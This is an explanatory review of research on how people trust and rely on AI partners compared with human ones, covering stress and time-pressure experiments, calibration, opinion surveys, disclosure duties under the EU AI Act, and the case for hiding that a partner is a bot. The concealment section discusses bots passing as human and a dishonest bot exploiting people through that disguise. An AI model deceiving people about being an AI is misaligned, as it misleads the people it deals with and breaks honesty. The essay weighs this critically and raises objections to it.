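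Neither prediction fully fits the results. If people rely on first impressions when they are in a hurry, they should distinguish less between good and poor advice. This happened with the AI adviser, but with the human adviser, people distinguished more under time pressure. Some of this pattern could easily be due to chance, because the study split 74 people between two advisers and reported separate results for each combination of accuracy and time pressure.

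#### No effect of the label or the timer

Voorter found no effect. The 71 participants, nearly all students aged 18 to 24, played a simplified trust game in which they saw another player's last three moves and chose "in" or "out". On 32 of their turns they also received advice, half of it labelled as ChatGPT's and half as another participant's. They played the first 16 of these turns without a time limit and the other 16 with a visible timer.

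Participants followed the advice roughly 41–42% of the time in all four combinations of label and timer. Neither the label (*p* = 0.55), the timer (*p* = 0.999) nor their combination (*p* = 0.80) had a detectable effect. The experiment had fewer participants than the 104 required by its sample-size calculation, and the estimates do not rule out a moderate effect. For the combination of label and timer, the odds of following the advice could be from 25% lower to 46% higher than the separate effects would suggest.

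The thesis describes the timer as a test of cognitive load, but a timer creates time pressure without giving people a second task. The timed turns also always came last, so if practice made participants follow advice less and the timer made them follow it more, the two effects could have cancelled out.

The human adviser was another participant, so players had no reason to think the adviser knew more than they did. Voorter contrasts this with an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which people followed ChatGPT's advice more often than a human expert's, even against their own judgement. ChatGPT's advice came with reasons, which may have mattered more than the ChatGPT label.

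### Experiments without a human partner

Other experiments put people under pressure with an AI partner but include no human partner for comparison, so they can show how pressure affects reliance on an AI but not whether it would affect reliance on a person in the same way.

In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf used the Trier Social Stress Test, in which participants typically give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel. Participants then had to learn a pattern with advice from two AI partners, one reliable and one unreliable, which alternated every ten rounds. Some could also earn money for good performance.

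Stress and money both affected whether participants relied on the reliable AI, and money had the stronger effect. Neither had much effect on reliance on the unreliable one. Participants were slower when they rejected the reliable AI's advice than when they accepted it, and slowest when they were both stressed and paid for performance. Stress therefore did not simply make them rush. The researchers suggest that rejecting good advice required more deliberate thought.

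#### Paying for mistakes

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) used money to raise the stakes for 302 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Each participant judged eight reviews for a bonus of $0.50 per correct answer, eight with the same bonus and a penalty of $0.80 per wrong answer, and eight with the bonus paid only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

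Participants gained $0.50 for each correct answer and lost $0.80 for each wrong one, so they had to be right 62% of the time to break even. People typically get only 55% of these reviews right, and at that rate they would lose about nine cents per review.

Haduong and Smith expected the penalty to make people use the advice more carefully. But with the penalty, participants who saw no explanation of the advice kept about 6% fewer of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong, and those who saw an explanation written by ChatGPT kept about 8% fewer. The ChatGPT group also corrected about 5% fewer of their mistakes when the AI was right. These changes were not statistically reliable in the main analysis.

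Time pressure was more harmful and reliably lowered accuracy. Participants took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 in the other conditions, so they hurried more than the limit required. Time pressure seems to have made them worse at telling good advice from bad. The researchers suggest instead that they relied more on the AI, but if that were all, they would also have corrected more of their own mistakes when the AI was right, and participants who saw explanations corrected fewer. People can become worse at judging advice from any adviser, so the result is no reason to think that people under pressure treat an AI differently from a person.

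*The Effect of Automated Agents on Individual Performance Under Induced Stress* (Singh and Ramchurn, 2023) found that pressure can also improve results, at least in a simple task. Its 32 participants moved numbered blocks on a screen for six minutes while the researchers counted down the time. Working alone, they sped up from about 10 seconds per block to 8. They also moved more blocks towards the end when working alongside slow automated agents, but not alongside fast ones. The agents were rivals rather than partners. The participants were also gaining practice as the deadline approached.

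#### Less trust but no less reliance

*Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction* (Yang, Zhu and Rau, 2026) measured trust and reliance under stress. Thirty-six people read about a mild, moderate or severe COVID-19 emergency and imagined themselves in it for three minutes. They then made choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to buy, and could change each choice after seeing a recommendation from an AI called NAO. The severe version worsened participants' mood and raised their skin conductance, a measure of sweating.

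The high-stress group rated its trust in NAO at 3.7 on a seven-point scale, and the low-stress group at 4.7. But the groups did not differ reliably in how often they accepted NAO's advice when it conflicted with their own choice. In one of the three tasks, buying supplies for a group, the stressed participants accepted it more often (55% against 30%). With only 12 people per group, an experiment would miss a real difference of this size more than half the time.

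Interviews suggest why trust and reliance might differ. Six of the 12 highly stressed participants said they were more inclined to consider NAO's advice when choosing for other people, because they thought it knew better what most people need. Although stress may have made them doubt the AI, having to choose for others also made them doubt their own judgment.

The drop in trust is not evidence of distrust towards AI, because there was no human adviser to compare with. The stressed participants might have trusted a human adviser one point less too. In *To trust, or not to trust*, stress also reduced trust in a trust game with no AI partner, although people whose bodies reacted more strongly to the stress tended to trust more.

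### Stress and perceived competence

No published experiment appears to have put people under stress, varied only whether their partner was labelled human or AI, and measured how competent they thought the partner was. It is therefore unknown whether stress widens or narrows the gap in perceived competence that Zhou and colleagues found.

In the spacecraft study, Qin and colleagues measured participants' pupils, which widen with arousal. As the craft passed through a ring, participants flying with the supposed AI had wider pupils than those in all-human teams, and the difference was clearest for the person steering up and down. Pupils also widened as the rings got smaller in all-human teams, but not consistently in teams with the supposed AI, perhaps because those participants were already highly aroused on the larger, easier rings.

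The wider pupils might mean that working with an AI is stressful in itself. They could also reflect mental effort, since these participants were pressing their controls far more often. The study did not manipulate stress separately from the label, so its measurements cannot show whether stress changes how people judge an AI.

The closest design is a planned experiment with the cooking game *Overcooked 2*. In *Two Many Cooks*, Rosero, Dinh and colleagues (2021) proposed pairing each of about 102 experienced players with a hidden experimenter, described as either a human or an AI. Each pair would play three levels with a low task load and three with a high one. The researchers predicted that a high load would harm communication and scores more with the supposed AI, because of how players saw their teammate. They do not seem to have published any results.

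Rosero and colleagues' plan would have tested workload rather than stress, and its measure of communication was open to bias. They defined good communication as the share of a player's commands that the teammate carried out. The experimenter playing the teammate would have known which label the player had seen, and could have unintentionally followed more commands under one label.

Students at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University propose another study, *Stress-Triggered Automation Reliance*, which would vary stress and whether a system is labelled as AI or traditional automation. They expect stress to make people comply more with the system, especially if they think it is AI. Neither label describes a human, so the results would not show how stress affects judgements of human and AI partners.

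A proper test would need many more people than most of these studies had. Suppose stress completely removed the average gap in perceived competence of about 0.46 standard deviations. An experiment that randomly assigned people to one label and one level of stress would need about 600 people, 150 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If stress changed the gap by only half as much, the experiment would need about 2,400 people. Samples this large would be slow and expensive to collect with the Trier Social Stress Test, which normally requires a live panel.

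## When a different expectation of an AI is justified

People cooperated less with partners labelled as bots, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call this a prejudice. The argument for that word is that trust should depend on how a partner behaves, and the AI and the human behave identically in a label-only comparison, so anyone who trusts them differently is biased.

### Does equal behaviour deserve equal trust?

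The experimenter knows that the AI and human partners behave identically, but a participant often meets only one of them, usually in a single session. A participant who has watched a partner judge eight bags correctly still has to guess whether the partner will get the ninth right, and how well similar systems or people usually do is relevant to that guess.

The label can also make the partner behave differently. The S++ bots in the prisoner's dilemma kept an "aspiration level", a target payoff that started at 3, the reward for mutual cooperation. When a bot earned less than its target, it tried other strategies and the target fell, which made it less likely to work towards mutual cooperation. The target fell further when participants knew they were playing a bot, because they betrayed it more. People who distrusted the bot may therefore have made it less cooperative.

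Trust is about what a partner will do next, sometimes in cases unlike any so far, and the second premise, that trust should follow behaviour, does not account for this. The label can help predict how a partner will do in new cases, because an AI's errors may cluster where a person's would not. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites an image-classification task in which people did better on some images and the AI on others. Your own sense of which images are hard is a fair guide to where another person will fail, but it may be a worse guide to where an AI will.

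It is uncertain how much worse. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts had rated easier, so human intuition about difficulty applies at least partly to AI.

A good answer may also be a weaker sign that the next one will be good when it comes from an AI rather than a human teammate. *The 99th percentile illusion in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues in which newer models were much more accurate than older ones but barely more consistent from one run to the next. The essay warns against assuming that a model is dependable because its best results are impressive.

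People can also hold a human partner to account. A screener who passes bags without checking them may be fired, which is a reason to take care even when nobody is watching. An AI can't be fired, although the company that built or used it may have to pay for any damage it causes. This can justify relying more on a human when the worry is carelessness or dishonesty. It doesn't justify thinking the human is better at spotting weapons, and it hardly applies to an anonymous partner in an experiment whom nobody will question.

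#### The track record

Defenders of the original argument can reply that a label is weak evidence once a partner has a track record. Suppose you expect a human to be right 90% of the time and an AI 80%, and you hold each expectation as firmly as if you had already seen ten answers. You then see *n* answers from each, and they do equally well. By the Beta model used earlier for the human partner's error, the gap between your expectations is now:

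10 points × 10 / (10 + *n*)

The gap shrinks to 5 points after 10 answers and 1 point after 90. People revise their beliefs more slowly than this. If they move half as far at each step, roughly as Biswas and colleagues found, the gap is still about 7 points after 10 answers and 3 points after 90.

The reply holds for repeated work of one kind, as long as people find out which answers were correct. It is much weaker when the task changes, because a record on grammar tasks may reveal little about skill at travel planning.

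A lower expectation of an AI is easier to justify when people have seen little of its work. Readers in the experiment by Böhm and colleagues rated ChatGPT as a less competent author after reading one short text, though they did not rate the text itself any lower. That is defensible, since one text shows only a small part of an author's competence. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had less justification, because some had watched the algorithm outperform the human at the task they were betting on. People in the prisoner's dilemma also had less justification, since they played at least 50 rounds with one partner and cooperated less with a supposed bot throughout. Some of them, however, may have judged the bot accurately and felt less guilty about betraying it.

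### Checking calibration

Calibration is the match between how competent people believe a partner is and how competent it actually is. People over-trust a partner when they rely on it more than its accuracy warrants, and under-trust it when they ignore its good advice.

Researchers can check calibration by asking people to predict a partner's accuracy and comparing the prediction with the partner's results. Biswas and colleagues asked participants, before the first question and after each answer, how likely the AI was to get the next question right. They fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel planning and 90% for questions about images. These figures are stylised, but their order roughly matches how well language models do on standard tests of these tasks.

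The comparison has to cover each type of task separately. Imagine a participant who expects 60% everywhere:

| Task | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 60% | 30% | 30 points too high |
| Travel planning | 60% | 60% | None |
| Questions about images | 60% | 90% | 30 points too low |

This person's estimate is correct on average. But suppose they are right 70% of the time on each of the three tasks when they work alone. They believe the AI is less accurate than that, so they answer every question themselves and score 70%. If they knew the AI's real accuracy on each task, they would hand over the questions about images and average 77%. Biswas and colleagues found that people decided whether to hand over a question mainly by how accurate they believed the AI to be, so mistakes like this can worsen results in practice.

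To find out whether the label distorts expectations, researchers also need predictions and results for a human partner. The distortion is:

(expected AI − actual AI) − (expected human − actual human)

Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70% of the time and the human 80%. If both are actually right 85% of the time, the person underrates the AI by 15 points and the human by 5, so the result is −15 − (−5) = −10. If the AI is right 75% of the time and the human 85%, the person underrates both by 5 points, so the result is zero and the lower expectation of the AI is justified.

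Ten answers are too few for the check, because a partner with a true accuracy of 60% can easily get anywhere from four to eight right. Even with 100 answers of one type, the margin of error is about 10 points either way.

Asking an AI how accurate it is would be quicker but unreliable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they went on to solve. In *SciPredict*, the models' stated confidence did not separate their right predictions from their wrong ones.

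### Whether opinions have kept up with the models

Public opinion of AI's abilities has risen only slightly since 2023. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Americans still think AI performs worse than people at every task the survey covered in both 2023 and 2026. The share who said "worse" fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, but hardly changed for hiring recommendations. Most of the shift was to "about as well" rather than "better". Models improved far more over the same three years, so opinion has probably lagged behind.

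How people rate AI against humans varies a lot by task. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Oracore.dev's *Anthropic’s survey turns AI anxiety into policy* reports that 75% thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, but only 44% thought so about service and support. Even where people rated AI highly, nearly half wanted no AI in their own work.

People who work at an AI company seem to see AI's current abilities much as the public does, but they expect more from it by 2030. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes an August 2026 survey in which 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees had similar views of what AI can do now. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the public and 91% of the staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than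 half of the staff think that by then AI could handle 80% or more of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar split, with experts expecting AI to assist with 80% of American working hours by 2030 and the public expecting 10%.

Anthropic's staff use today's models constantly, so the public's agreement with them about the present is some evidence that the public doesn't badly underrate those models. But both groups could be wrong. The staff also have different jobs and may be better at using AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less.

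People seem to be too confident in AI on easy tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks and use it more than they predict. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. More than 21% used it to work out what day it would be two days after Monday. They may have misjudged how much effort AI would save, or used it out of habit, so they were not necessarily wrong about its accuracy.

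People in 2026 probably underestimate AI on some difficult tasks and overestimate how much it helps them on trivial ones. None of these surveys compared predicted with measured accuracy, so they can't show how large either error is. Gallup's respondents, for instance, may have been thinking of very different systems when they answered about medical advice.

### The argument for concealing the AI

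If an AI label makes people treat a good partner badly, a company might leave it off. The best-known evidence for this is a 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, who describe a trade-off between transparency and efficiency.

Cooperation between people declined over the 50 rounds, while cooperation with bots stayed steady. Bots that passed as human therefore received more cooperation than real humans did. Bots truthfully labeled as bots received less than known humans for much of the game, and caught up only because cooperation between people had fallen so far. The label reduced cooperation by roughly ten points, which probably cost the players money, since those who cooperated more also earned more (a correlation of 0.58 with bots and 0.52 with humans).

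The researchers also tried to remove the bias without hiding anything, by advising people to treat the bot like a human, but this changed nothing. "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice," Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots*.

That conclusion is too strong because the study tested only a single one-sentence message. Players were not told how often the bot cooperated or that it rewarded cooperation, so they had little reason to believe the message. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also limit their claim to one kind of disclosure and one kind of efficiency. They suggest that a bot label might even help in other settings, for example when someone has to give negative feedback that they would be embarrassed to give to a person.

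#### Objections to concealment

The obvious objection to concealment is that it deceives people. It is also hard to see how they could consent, since a bot can't ask for permission to pass as human without giving itself away. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues therefore suggest that the public would have to agree to a general policy in advance. They compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, but accept that the comparison is imperfect. A screen makes hiring fairer as well as more efficient, whereas hiding a bot's identity improves efficiency but somewhat undermines respect and dignity.

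The games by Dvorak and colleagues roughly test a policy of general notice. Players who knew only that ChatGPT might be deciding behaved much as they did towards a human, so general notice may preserve cooperation. It could also make people suspicious of everyone. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, only 64% of those who talked to a human adviser believed the adviser was human, even though the researchers had told them so.

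Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics researcher at Umeå University, told *Scientific American* that people should be able to find out afterwards whether they had dealt with a bot. But she said that when she calls customer service with a simple question, "I just want to get my answer." Mittelstadt, quoted in Nature Middle East (2019), wants people to have a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever a conversation could cause material or psychological harm. He adds that talking to another person has benefits that are hard to measure and easy to lose in the pursuit of efficiency.

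Concealing that an adviser or partner is an AI can also cause over-reliance. If you think a travel adviser is human, you may assume that they remember last week's call or have checked that the hotel is open. You would also look for the mistakes people make and miss the ones a language model makes. Players benefit from cooperating more when their partner cooperates, as S++ usually did, but a dishonest bot could use the same disguise to exploit people.

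### Disclosure duties in the European Union

In the European Union (EU), concealment of this kind is now mostly illegal. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty covers systems built for a genuine two-way exchange with consumers or professionals. The notice must be clear and present from the start of the first interaction.

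An exception applies when it is obvious that the partner is an AI, meaning that an average person who is reasonably well informed and observant would realise it. The Commission wants providers to interpret the exception narrowly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A grace period for the separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content ended on 2 December 2026, and it covered only systems already on the market before August. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 gives companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems. But the Commission still gives 2 August as the starting date for Article 50.

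The European Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July. Its announcement, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), gives the purpose of disclosure as reducing the risk of deception and manipulation. Its explanation of Article 50 adds that a notice lets people "calibrate their trust". A notice that the partner is an AI can only partly do this, because it gives the same information to people who overrate AI and people who underrate it, and doesn't include how accurate the system is at the task.

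### Correcting expectations openly

Short instructions have had mixed results. Telling people to treat the bot like a human did not work, but in the experiment by Walliser and colleagues, telling people that their performance depended on their partner's removed the disadvantage of having a supposed AI as a partner. This instruction described the task, so participants did not have to accept a claim about the machine without evidence.

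Another option is to state the partner's competence. In the trust game with selfish and well-meaning receivers, people gave slightly more to receivers described as highly skilled. So people respond to stated competence, but those ratings were invented and had little to do with the task. A company that stated accuracy for a real task would need to measure it separately for each type of question, since an average could mislead people as badly as the 60% in the table above.

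People can also practise with the partner and see which answers are right. Biswas and colleagues gave participants ten questions of each type with immediate feedback. Suppose someone expects the AI to get 70% of grammar questions right, again as firmly as if they had seen ten answers. If three of the next ten answers are correct, the Beta model would lower this estimate to 50%. A person who adjusts half as much after each answer would still expect nearly 60%, about twice the true figure. Ten questions are therefore too few to correct a large error, particularly if people bring it from another task.

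Longer practice does not necessarily teach people when to trust a partner. Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate the proportions of orange and blue in a moving pattern, see a machine's recommendation and then revise their estimates. After every trial, participants saw how far off they and the machine had been. Some gave more trust to recommendations that were far from their own estimates, and others gave less. But most commonly, participants moved a similar fraction of the way to the recommendation however far away it was.

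Averaging your estimate with the machine's is a crude rule that works fairly well. If the machine's typical error is half the size of yours and its errors are unrelated to yours, moving halfway to its recommendation cuts your typical error by about 44%. The best fixed rule is to move 80% of the way, which cuts it by about 55%. People who average therefore get most of the benefit without knowing exactly how good the machine is. But if the machine's typical error were three times yours, moving halfway would make your typical error about 58% larger.

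The clearest success came from letting people work with labelled partners and compare them. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, people who could see which candidates were bots avoided them at first but later came to prefer them. They saw what their chosen partner returned and could invest with a different one next time. In the prisoner's dilemma, people stayed with one partner for the whole game, so those who doubted a bot had no human to compare it with.
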